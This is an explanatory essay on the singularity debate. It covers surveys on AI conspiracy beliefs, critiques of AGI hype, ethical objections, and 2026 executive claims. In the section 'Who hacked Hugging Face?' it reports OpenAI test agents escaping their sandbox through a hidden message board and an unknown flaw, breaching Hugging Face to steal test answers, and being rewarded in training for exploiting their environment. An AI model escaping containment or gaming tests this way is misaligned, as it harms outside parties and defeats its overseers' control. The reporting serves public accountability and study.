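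People who don't believe in AI conspiracies may still feel unsafe. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), based on a representative survey of 10,294 Chinese adults, argues that people can trust AI while remaining alert to its risks.

### A questionnaire from Turkey

Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Future*, set out to build a standard questionnaire, the Artificial Intelligence Conspiracy Beliefs Scale. They wrote 49 statements based on theories from social networks and worries from studies of AI anxiety. Language and measurement experts removed five. In May and June 2024, 788 people in Turkey rated the remaining 44 from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers used half the sample to find groups of statements that people answered in similar ways, dropped statements that fitted no group or more than one, and checked the result on the other half. The final scale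 has 30 statements in five parts.

The averages below combine the published figures for women and men.

| Part | Statements | Average score | Correlation with general conspiracy belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global control | 8 | 3.4 | .44 |
| Disinformation | 5 | 3.7 | .42 |
| Human labour and human intelligence | 7 | 3.9 | .43 |
| Arms rivalry and world peace | 5 | 4.0 | .46 |
| Relationships and social influence | 5 | 4.0 | .38 |

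The full scale had a correlation of .51 with a short test of general conspiracy belief, which includes statements such as that somebody is hiding evidence of contact with aliens. This supports the scale's validity, since people who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others. But the scale correlated more strongly with anxiety about AI replacing workers (.65) and with other kinds of AI anxiety (.62 and .56). It also correlated with the feeling that society is falling apart (.38). The scale therefore seems to measure worry about AI at least as much as belief in conspiracies.

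The scores also suggest that this scale may measure something other than conspiracy belief. Americans in Zhao and colleagues' first study mostly disagreed with statements about AI plots, while the Turkish participants agreed on average with every part of the scale. They agreed least with the part on global control, whose name comes closest to describing a plot, and most with the parts on war and personal relationships. Graduates scored slightly higher than people who had only finished high school (3.75 against 3.51). That would be odd for a measure of conspiracy belief, because people who think analytically are usually less likely to hold such beliefs, as Lin and colleagues themselves note. The result would make more sense if many of the statements were predictions that educated people had read about in the news.

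These averages don't describe Turkey as a whole. Participants found the survey through internet forums, Facebook and WhatsApp and were not paid, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. The participants' average age was 25, and 88 per cent were university students or graduates. Each person took the survey only once, so it is unclear how stable a person's score is. The scale also still needs testing in other languages.

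### Forecast or conspiracy belief?

Lin and colleagues give one of their original 49 statements as an example: "AI systems will surpass human intelligence and eventually become capable of ruling humans". This is a forecast. It may be false, but it mentions no plotters or secret. Good, Vinge and Chalmers could all have agreed with it. Even Walsh, who doubts that there will be a singularity, expected machines to surpass human intelligence.

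Other statements come closer to describing a plot. *Evaluating the psychometric properties of the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale* quotes one from an older general questionnaire, that a "small, secret group of people" is responsible for all major world decisions. The next table compares this statement with four about AI.

| Statement, in short | From | Who is acting? | In secret? | With bad intentions? |
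|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will surpass people and become able to rule them | Lin and colleagues | Nobody named | No | No |
| A handful of humans will be behind an AI-controlled world order | Lin and colleagues | A small group | Hinted at | Not stated |
| Governments and companies use AI to monitor people constantly | Zhao and colleagues | Governments and companies | Not stated | Invasion of privacy |
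| AI gathers information in order to control humanity | Zhao and colleagues | AI | Not stated | Yes |
| A small, secret group makes all major world decisions | General questionnaire | A small group | Yes | Not stated |

The original statement about a handful of humans said that they would direct humanity in their own interests. The experts' revision left that out, though it was the clearest sign of bad intentions. The revised statement could be a warning about concentrated power, which many people give without suspecting a plot.

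The study by Zhao and colleagues has a milder version of the same problem. Some governments and companies openly use AI to watch people, so a newspaper reader can agree that this happens. The researchers also treated the statements about human plotters and AI plotters as measuring one belief, because people who accepted one kind usually accepted the other (r = .78). But one of the three measures they used to check this decision gave a poor result, and two beliefs can be correlated without being the same.

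It is unclear whether the Turkish scale still includes the statement about machines ruling humans, because the article identifies the thirty remaining statements only by codes, such as GC5 and HUM4, and leaves the wording of the original statements to a supplement. If the statement is still included, a person who strongly agrees with it scores 0.13 points higher on the whole scale than if they strongly disagreed. If it belongs to the global control part, the difference on that part is half a point, twice the gap between women and men. Lin and colleagues also made a five-statement version, with one statement from each part. If the statement were in that version, the difference would be 0.8 points.

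If the statement was removed, the problem is smaller but remains, because similar statements may still be in the scale. Suppose someone expects AI to destroy jobs, fuel an arms race and damage friendships, but rejects every claim about global control and disinformation. If the statements in each part of the scale match that part's name, this person could strongly agree with 17 statements and strongly disagree with 13, for an average of 3.27. That average falls on the believing side of the scale, even though the person may not believe in any plot.

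A high score therefore doesn't show that someone is a conspiracy theorist. The correlation between scores and anxiety also doesn't show that conspiracy theories make people anxious, since some of the statements may just describe what anxious people fear. Lin and colleagues suggest that governments could use the scale to find people prone to AI conspiracy theories and design programmes for them. It would be sensible to give the scale to AI researchers first. If they scored as high as Icke's followers, the scale couldn't be used to distinguish the two groups.

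A newer study, *Komplo Raporu* ("Conspiracy Report") by Engin, Erensü and colleagues (2026), has a much better sample but the same weakness. It used a 2024 survey of 1,587 adults across Turkey. Interviewers visited randomly selected addresses, and only 13 per cent of participants had a university education. Fifty-nine per cent were worried about AI, and most believed that it would surpass the human mind and control people's lives. The report presents these two expectations as AI conspiracy theories, although it defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation that attributes events to deliberate plotting by a group.

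In the same report, 24 per cent of respondents agreed that developed countries had planned climate change to hold back the others. This statement is a much better test of conspiracy belief than the one about AI because it includes plotters, a plan and a motive. The AI statement was a forecast, so the much higher agreement with it doesn't show that AI conspiracy theories are more popular in Turkey than climate ones.

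Some researchers deliberately use a loose definition of conspiracy belief. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of whether conversations with AI reduce conspiracy beliefs, sorted participants' answers by the everyday meaning of the term and accepted "cryptid sightings", such as reports of unknown animals. A loose definition is reasonable for finding people to talk to but poor for counting believers. The problem extends beyond AI. According to *Measuring Belief in Conspiracy Theories Across Borders*, existing scales for specific conspiracy beliefs contain material that doesn't belong in them, and researchers have rarely tested them well.

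Researchers could partly fix this problem for AI by asking survey respondents separately whether machines will surpass people, whether machines might escape control, and whether a group is secretly arranging this. They could then see how many people who accept the forecasts also believe in the plot.

### Heaven's argument about AGI

The journalist Will Douglas Heaven extended the term even further in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), which compared belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself to a conspiracy theory. The article appeared in MIT Technology Review on 30 October 2025, in a series on conspiracy theories. Heaven writes that AGI is "not exactly" a conspiracy theory, and he doesn't dispute the field's achievements. He says a conspiracy theory needs a scheme flexible enough to survive disappointment, a better future for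 those who uncover hidden truths, and a hope of salvation.

He finds all three in AGI. The term has no agreed definition, so it is hard to prove anyone wrong, and believers move their dates when a prediction fails. His example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2025. It was a smaller advance than many had hoped, and they then expected AGI a little later. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles, told him about a group in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, the others decided the dead must have done something wrong.

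Heaven's example of hidden truths is "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, which divides people into those who see what is coming and those who don't. In Heaven's comparison, the salvation is a machine that will cure diseases and end poverty. Heaven also describes how the idea of AGI moved from the fringe into the mainstream, as some conspiracy theories do. Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel for a book title and later co-founded DeepMind, recalled that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put you on the "lunatic fringe".

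These are good observations about how people protect a belief, but none of the three ingredients is part of Zhao and colleagues' definition. Religions, political movements and bad investments can all have them. A conspiracy theory needs a malicious group and a secret, whereas companies announce their plans for AGI publicly. Heaven accepts that believers in AGI don't accuse a hidden elite of holding it back.

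Near the end he suggests a possible elite himself, asking whether the "shadowy puppet masters" might be the company leaders who promote AGI, since they profit most from it. He quotes an unnamed executive who said AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because a longer wait makes it hard to recruit people. The remark shows an incentive to exaggerate, but companies can exaggerate in public without any secret agreement. This suggestion is the closest the article comes to a conspiracy theory. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes the more defensible claim that the people who warn loudest about existential risk have helped speed up the industry, which they could have done without intending to.

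Some readers left out Heaven's qualification. Genetic Literacy Project's *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025) reprinted part of the article under a headline that called this fear "just another conspiracy theory". The headline also changed the subject from the belief that AGI is coming, which many people hold with delight, to a fear. Mind Matters, another website, welcomed the article and said that fame and fortune come from telling a terrifying story.

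David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who expected AGI in about five years, told Heaven that the comparison with faith was "completely backwards". He thought the sceptics were denying the obvious, though he agreed that nobody knew for sure. Goertzel replied that experts had also dismissed powered flight before it happened. His reply shows only that experts can be wrong, since they have also dismissed many inventions that never worked.

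Heaven called a machine that surpasses people at everything "a dream, unmoored from reality", and the philosopher Shannon Vallor told him there was no real evidence that AGI was coming. The results of 2026 are a better answer to both claims. By December, mathematicians had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI, a model had chosen AI experiments more efficiently than the best human experts, and METR had found capabilities at Anthropic improving nearly twice as fast as before. None of this is AGI in the full sense, but it is evidence that AGI is coming, and believers were right not to give up over one disappointing product.

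Heaven's complaint that the predicted dates for AGI keep moving has held up better. Someone who always expects AGI next year, on a definition that can change, can't be proved wrong. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor avoids this problem because it has written rules and ends in 2029.

Whether AGI arrives also doesn't settle whether belief in it was a conspiracy theory. Some conspiracies are real, and the people who suspected American officials of secretly plotting to cover up the Watergate burglary were right. A forecast of AGI doesn't require a secret plot, even if the forecast is wrong. The results of 2026 make the forecast more credible, but they lend little support to the promise of salvation that Heaven found attached to it, since a machine can prove theorems without ending poverty.

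## Ethical objections to thinking in terms of a singularity

Heaven and Krueger disagreed about whether AGI is coming. Some critics think the idea of a singularity changes how people act today for the worse, an objection that would matter even if AGI were coming.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

In June 2023, a month after the statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published the editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* discusses the editorial critically and quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears of an apocalypse must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The present harms that concern critics include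 biased decisions by software, faked pornography and misinformation.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges each step of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. For example, critics say such talk has increased hype and investment, but the paper replies that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry, and that more investment need not mean less attention to present harms. It accepts that some distraction is likely when a warning concerns only future machines and openly plays down the harms of existing ones.

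Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract readers. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, while those in the second were half American and half British. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

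Participants in three groups read five headlines with opening lines. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only about its present harms and a third only about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

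The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about existential threats differed from those of the control group. An asterisk marks differences that were still statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not comparable | +0.25* |
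| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not comparable | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about catastrophe made people take it more seriously and, if anything, also made them think AI more capable of present harms. The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance. The third experiment was larger and included the same question, partly to check that result, and the drop disappeared. Participants in every group of that experiment also considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

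This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, in which a frightened reader stops caring about bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence on whether stories about extinction take space from stories about those problems. The experiments compared people who read the headlines with people who read nothing, but a newspaper that prints a story about extinction may leave out one about faulty welfare software. Participants also didn't have to choose what to read, and the researchers measured their opinions right after they read the headlines, not what they paid attention to the following month.

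A survey of the public also can't show what happens in parliaments and foundations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the questions that Hoes and Gilardi leave open. A legislature has limited time for hearings, and a foundation can't spend the same money on two researchers. To test the charge there, researchers would have to count hearings, bills and grants before and after the warnings of 2023, and allow for the effect of ChatGPT, which increased interest in every kind of AI risk.

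Even if such a count found that the warnings drew attention away from other problems, they could still be justified, depending on how likely the catastrophe is. Similarly, whether a hospital should move nurses from other wards to a new intensive care ward depends on how many patients need intensive care.

### If it is bound to happen

Vinge claimed that nobody could stop the singularity. If he was right, there is little point in asking whether people should build superintelligent machines. Some critics think the idea does the most harm by discouraging that question.

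Fisher and Severini distinguish the weak belief that AI will probably transform society from the strong belief that it certainly will. They attribute the strong belief to Altman, because he wrote in 2021 that the coming future was "unstoppable", and to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later ran Microsoft's AI division. Suleyman doesn't share Kurzweil's view that the universe has a purpose, but Fisher and Severini think he reaches the same certainty by treating technology as if it had a will of its own.

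They argue that to be certain, you would have to know that intelligence can exist outside biology, that old patterns of progress will continue, and that inventions will keep coming faster than the obstacles to further inventions. The 2026 measurements have made the weak belief much more plausible than it was when they wrote in January 2025. But no measurement of AI could establish the strong belief, because it is also a prediction about what governments and companies will choose to do.

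The AI Now Institute, an American group that studies the power of technology companies, says AGI gives the industry's plans a "veneer of inevitability". If people believe that some company will build AGI whatever happens, governments have an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already affects people. Supporters can also use the promise of AGI to justify almost any expense or harm. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, has argued for building more data centres despite their effect on the climate, because he thinks people are too badly organised to solve climate change and AGI has the best chance of solving it. The institute compares this to the 1980s, when the United States spent a billion dollars on an ambitious AI programme, partly out of fear of Japan, and got very little for it.

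Hanna and Bender (2025) say in *The Myth of AGI* that such promises also helped motivate the proposed ban on state AI laws that Bannon fought. The Senate rejected the ban, which suggests that legislators did not feel bound by those promises.

Fisher and Severini add that the belief can make itself true. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors thought it was. A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a probability q that its rival will build a dangerous machine whatever the laboratory does. Let D be the harm from building the machine, after subtracting any profit, and L the extra loss if the rival gets it first. If the rival would stop too, stopping saves D. If the rival goes ahead, stopping costs L. The laboratory should therefore stop when

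(1 − q)D > qL, which is the same as q < D/(D + L)

If D is four times L, the laboratory should stop if it thinks its rival is less than 80 per cent likely to go ahead. But if it is certain that the rival will go ahead, q is 1 and it should never stop, however large D is. Two laboratories that are both terrified of the machine will therefore both build it if each is certain that the other will.

The calculation also shows how people who agree that superintelligence is coming can reach opposite conclusions about what to do. Yudkowsky expects such a machine to kill everyone no matter who builds it, so on his view L is close to zero and a laboratory loses nothing by stopping. The heads of laboratories tend to think it matters a great deal who comes first, which makes L large. A treaty with inspections would lower q, which could change their decision even if their fears stayed the same.

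So someone can believe in an intelligence explosion without believing that it must happen. The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional. Chalmers's argument has the condition "absent defeaters", which leaves room for a ban. The pause letter of 2023 and the Statement on Superintelligence of 2025 would have been pointless if their signers had thought AI development couldn't be stopped. Hanna and Bender mention that Yudkowsky would go as far as bombing a data centre, though they describe it as one that a superintelligence has taken over. In 2023 he proposed that governments agree to limit the training of AI and be willing to destroy data centres that broke the agreement. The proposal is alarming, but it assumes that governments can still prevent the outcome he fears.

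AI Now argues that such warnings speed up the industry because they make AI look more powerful than it is, which attracts more users and investors and encourages an arms race with China. It also argues that they lead people to debate whether AI should go faster or slower instead of what it is for. The criticism has some merit, since several founders of leading laboratories were worried about superintelligence before they started their companies. But it concerns the effects the warnings have had in practice, and most of it would no longer apply if a ban succeeded.

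Societies have declined to use some technologies that once looked unstoppable. After Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, many people expected a cloned human being within a few years. Dozens of countries banned human cloning, and thirty years later there is still no confirmed case. But it promised little profit and no military advantage, so it was much easier to give up than AI would be.

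### Who hacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. To see how far they could go, it had switched off the safeguards it uses in its commercial products, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the models off the internet.

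The models worked as thousands of agents, copies that carry out tasks by themselves. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they turned a tool for storing software into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on it. They then used a previously unknown flaw in the same tool to reach the internet. They attacked Hugging Face because it stored solutions to the test they were taking.

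The table combines the accounts in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) and *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), both based on OpenAI's technical report.

| 2026 | The agents | OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the message board and reached the internet | An internal team noticed both |
| 27 June | Were using the message board to move through the network | Got an alert from a monitoring tool and decided not to stop the test |
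| 11 to 13 July | Ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud system | Detected suspicious activity |
| 20 to 21 July | | Told Hugging Face, then the public |

Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had gone to the police, but it did not know whose agent it was. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

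In its headline, OpenAI (2026) described the event as a security incident that the two companies would "partner to address". Much of the press described it as a machine escaping its makers, as in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media laboratory, summed up the message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model".

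Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, think this language could help OpenAI legally. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating, and if they focus on how the models behaved rather than on how managers designed and ran the test, they may make the company's defence for it. The worry is realistic, because the main American law against hacking covers intentional access, and OpenAI can say that nobody there intended this. A negligence claim would not require intent and would depend on such things as the decision of 27 June.

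In The National's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026), two people who disagree about much else in AI both held OpenAI responsible for the incident. Gebru, who considers talk of superintelligence a cover for companies, complained that the press was writing about rogue models and "not what OpenAI just did". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, said that if a chemical company announced that an especially strong product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood, nobody would admire the chemical.

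Others see the behaviour itself as the important evidence. OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, study the incident for six days. One of them wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also called it a warning shot. Researchers told Axios that improved security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, which implies that the problem went beyond a badly built sandbox.

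These two readings are compatible. According to Sabin, OpenAI found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to look for weaknesses in their surroundings when their assigned tools didn't work, and some received rewards for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead broke in, copied the original and got full credit. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to teach this, which is why it worries researchers, but the company's staff chose the training method and the rewards. The finding is therefore evidence both of a danger in the technology and of what the company did.

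Spiegel explains that most philosophers think AI agents can't bear moral responsibility, because they have no goals of their own and can't justify what they do. She also discusses Daniel Dennett's view that you can understand a machine's behaviour by treating it as having intentions, without treating it as a moral agent. People already do this with animals. Saying that a dog attacked someone doesn't excuse the owner, and it tells the neighbours something useful about the dog.

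Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of superintelligence very seriously, combines both readings. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, he rejects the theory that the story was marketing and blames OpenAI for a "total lack of oversight". He writes that OpenAI "just didn't look" and that the models had not worked hard to hide from it.

The incident provides little evidence about an intelligence explosion. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they were redesigning themselves. It is relevant to Vinge's doubts about confinement because the agents escaped their sandbox, although they were not superhuman in general and had been told to act like hackers.

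Blaming the right people also depends on knowing what they did. The public knows about the missed warnings mainly because OpenAI published them, and Platformer points out that nothing required the company to give so much detail. A company that expected to be blamed for every warning it missed might publish less next time, unless the law made it publish.

### Who may decide for everyone?

Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that people should develop a superintelligent machine only for the benefit of all humanity, but such a machine could benefit people who never consented to it. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient has done wrong even if the operation succeeds, and a few companies that transformed everyone's life without asking would be in a similar position.

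Nobody could opt out of living in a world with superintelligence the way a patient can refuse an operation. In Kurzweil's version of the future, someone who declined to merge with machines would still share the planet with people who had merged.

AI Now already sees a smaller version of the problem in predictions about the end of work, which treat workers as the "subjects" of a great change rather than as people with a say in it. Nurses have had to fight for a voice in how hospitals use AI, and sometimes they were included in discussions but had no real influence. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the complaint to poorer countries, where misinformation has already done serious damage and people have little influence over which risk rich countries call the most important.

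It is much harder to say what proper consent would be. If everyone had to agree, a single person could veto any large change, and someone would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. A majority of Americans can't consent on behalf of Nigerians. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for strong public support without saying whose or how strong. A ban also imposes a decision on everyone, including people with fatal diseases that a superintelligence might have learned to cure.

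Bostrom made the case against waiting in "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005), in which a dragon representing ageing eats thousands of people a day and wise men argue that this gives life its meaning. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from age-related causes. If the machine would have saved them, a one-year delay means some 60 million more deaths.

His own earlier reasoning supports the opposite conclusion, however. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he calculated that, counting everyone who could ever live, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Humanity's future could last billions of years, and one per cent of a billion is ten million. The two arguments differ in whose interests they count. Someone dying now may reasonably want to take a risk that future generations, who can't be asked, would want humanity to avoid.

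### Should people want to be surpassed?

Some critics would object to the aim even if everyone agreed to it. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, to "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence" (the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, which defended the rights of workers during the Industrial Revolution. The choice of date presents AI as a question of work and justice, where the Church has long claimed a say, as well as one of technology.

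*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, says that a person's worth depends on a dignity that comes from being created in the image of God, not on skills or achievements. It warns that comparing human intelligence too closely with AI can lead people to value one another for the work they can do.

This challenges an assumption behind much talk of the singularity, that more intelligence makes a being more valuable. The young Yudkowsky assumed something like it in 1998, when he thought human extinction might not be so horrible if something greater came of it. People can reject the assumption without believing in God. Most people think that a baby and a Nobel prizewinner have the same right to live, and if greater ability doesn't make one person worth more than another, it is hard to see why it should make machines worth more than people.

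Bostrom accepts that all people have equal dignity but denies that this rules out enhancement. In "In Defence of Posthuman Dignity" (2005), he argues that dignity can mean either a moral status that everyone has equally or a kind of excellence that people have in different degrees. Improving people's memory or health could increase their excellence without reducing anyone's status. He also argues that what is natural is not always good, since cancer, malaria and dementia are natural. He adds that a hunter-gatherer might already consider modern people posthuman.

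This is a persuasive defence of letting individuals improve themselves, but the Church doesn't object to curing dementia either. The disagreement begins beyond medicine, where the aim is to leave human limits behind altogether. Catholics tend to see some of those limits, such as needing other people, as part of a good life, while transhumanists want each person to decide which ones are worth keeping.

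Bostrom also answers the fear that enhanced people would oppress the rest. He says peaceful societies already contain people of very different strength and talent, and enhanced people would only widen that range. But today's differences are small, and even the most talented people depend on others for food and company. Chalmers defines superintelligence as being at least as far beyond human intelligence as a person is beyond a mouse, and no society has ever had to protect equal rights across a gap that large.

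## Company leaders say the singularity has begun, 2025 to 2026

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, began his June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Until 2025, people who argued about the singularity had nearly always placed it in the future.

Yudkowsky had used "event horizon" for the point beyond which nobody can predict the future, but Altman went on to make many predictions. He expected AI to produce new insights in 2026 and thought robots might be doing real-world tasks in 2027. He said people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He also described progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which is the accelerating change described in Kurzweil's books. An event horizon is hard to locate on such a curve, as is Kurzweil's "knee of the curve".

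Altman was more cautious about an intelligence explosion. He called researchers' use of AI to speed up AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but said it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without people. He also described other feedback loops, in which the money AI earns pays for more data centres and robots may some day build robots. His evidence that the takeoff had started was thin. He wrote that existing systems were smarter than people in many ways and that scientists said AI had made them two or three times as productive. Such reports are weak evidence, because the programmers in METR's study that year felt faster while working more slowly.

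Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman's essay tried to convince people everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. Altman did list solving the alignment problem as the first of two things the industry should do.

### From Musk's post to Stripe's letter

In January 2026 Elon Musk wrote that "we have entered the singularity", according to Jeremy Kahn's *Fortune* article from that November, *Welcome to the singularity*. He repeated the claim on 22 July. Neither short post defined the word or offered evidence, so it is impossible to tell which sense he meant. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, points out in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that Musk had been making such claims since 2017.

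Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in May that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that Hassabis called the progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal. So he was describing an approach to the singularity, not its arrival. Marcus thought this was a safer claim.

Altman went further than his essay in a podcast released on 25 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said. He said he had waited for it all his life and expected it to be "hugely positive". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interprets this as a claim that AI could now improve itself, which would be an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't claim that in the remarks it quotes.

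The online payments company Stripe gave the most exact date. Its founders, the brothers Patrick and John Collison, told investors on 19 August that they had "decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" and had been working on that basis since, according to TechSpot (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they meant a turning point in long-term trends. This meaning is closest to the idea of the singularity as accelerating change.

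They had figures to support this. Stripe told Kahn that the number of companies incorporating through its service had more than doubled, and that new sign-ups had risen by 50 per cent in a year. The median new customer of 2026 was also earning 50 per cent more than the median customer of 2025 had at the same stage. But Stripe's customers are not typical of the economy. They include 88 per cent of the fifty AI companies on a well-known *Forbes* list, so Stripe would notice an AI boom before most businesses did. Kahn also cites an analysis of American census data that found a smaller change. One-person firms had increased by 20 per cent since 2025, while new firms with several people had hardly increased. AI does seem to be helping people to start businesses alone, but that could happen without any machine being smarter than its users.

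The letter also described a future "quadrillion-dollar world". World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, and at 3 per cent annual growth it would pass $1 quadrillion in about seventy years. Reaching that level by the early 2040s would require growth of about 15 per cent a year.

### Jack Clark's lecture in Bangkok

Jack Clark, a former journalist who co-founded Anthropic and leads its policy work, writes *Import AI*, a newsletter about AI research that includes short science-fiction stories. The story in issue 482 is set in 2033, when machines are not allowed to use their own inventions until people can explain them. Experts walk through enormous buildings designed to help them understand the inventions.

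On 17 October 2026 Clark gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and he published the text as *Import AI 477*. He told the economists and central bankers that the singularity was "here", and that convincing evidence of it had appeared during the year. He defined it as a time when AI makes science and technology advance so fast that people struggle to keep up.

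In support, Clark quoted Vinge's 1993 paper on how greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress, and its description of "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Later in the lecture he cited an economic model's figure for 2030, so he used Vinge's explanation for the speed but not the idea of a point beyond which prediction fails. He also left out Vinge's prediction that the human era would end, having said that he would concentrate on the benefits and write about the dangers later.

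His evidence came mostly from science:

- AI systems had proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems, including the Jacobian conjecture, a question about when polynomial equations can be reversed.
- Researchers had used AI to design viruses and drug candidates, and AI could increasingly run laboratory equipment.
- The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions from many fields, had risen from 8 per cent in January 2025 to 67.7 per cent.
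- The best score on FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, had risen from 2 per cent in late 2024 to 94 per cent.

He finished with TheoPhysEval, a set of fifty unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties. When the researchers looked into its apparent mistakes, its responses maintained that the official answers were wrong, and in several cases the physicists found subtle errors in their own calculations. The final score was 49 out of 50. Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists involved, said he knew of nobody who could solve a significant fraction of the problems without AI.

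This is impressive, though checking answers only where the model disagrees with the experts tends to raise its score, because mistakes they share go unchecked. People also chose the problems and knew that each had an answer, while a working physicist often doesn't know whether a problem has one.

Clark then argued that frontier science tests creativity, so a machine that succeeds at it should also be able to do creative AI research, with a possibly "explosive" effect. He was only forecasting this intelligence explosion, so the singularity that he told the IMF had begun was accelerating change. In May, in *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) had given a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. By October, after seeing the *TasteVal* results on AI's choice of experiments, he thought 2027 more likely than 2028.

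### The $44 trillion economy

Clark said that American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-esque" conditions. The figure comes from one of three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Anthropic Institute. They say the scenarios are not predictions and assign them no probabilities.

Their model divides the economy into tasks. Its inputs are the share of tasks AI can affect, how often people use AI for those tasks, and how much each use saves. Multiplying the first two gives the share of all work that people or firms do with AI.

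| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often AI is used for them | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly growth | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment among office and professional workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
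| Stock of ideas compared with no AI | | +0.07% | +0.20% | +0.61% |

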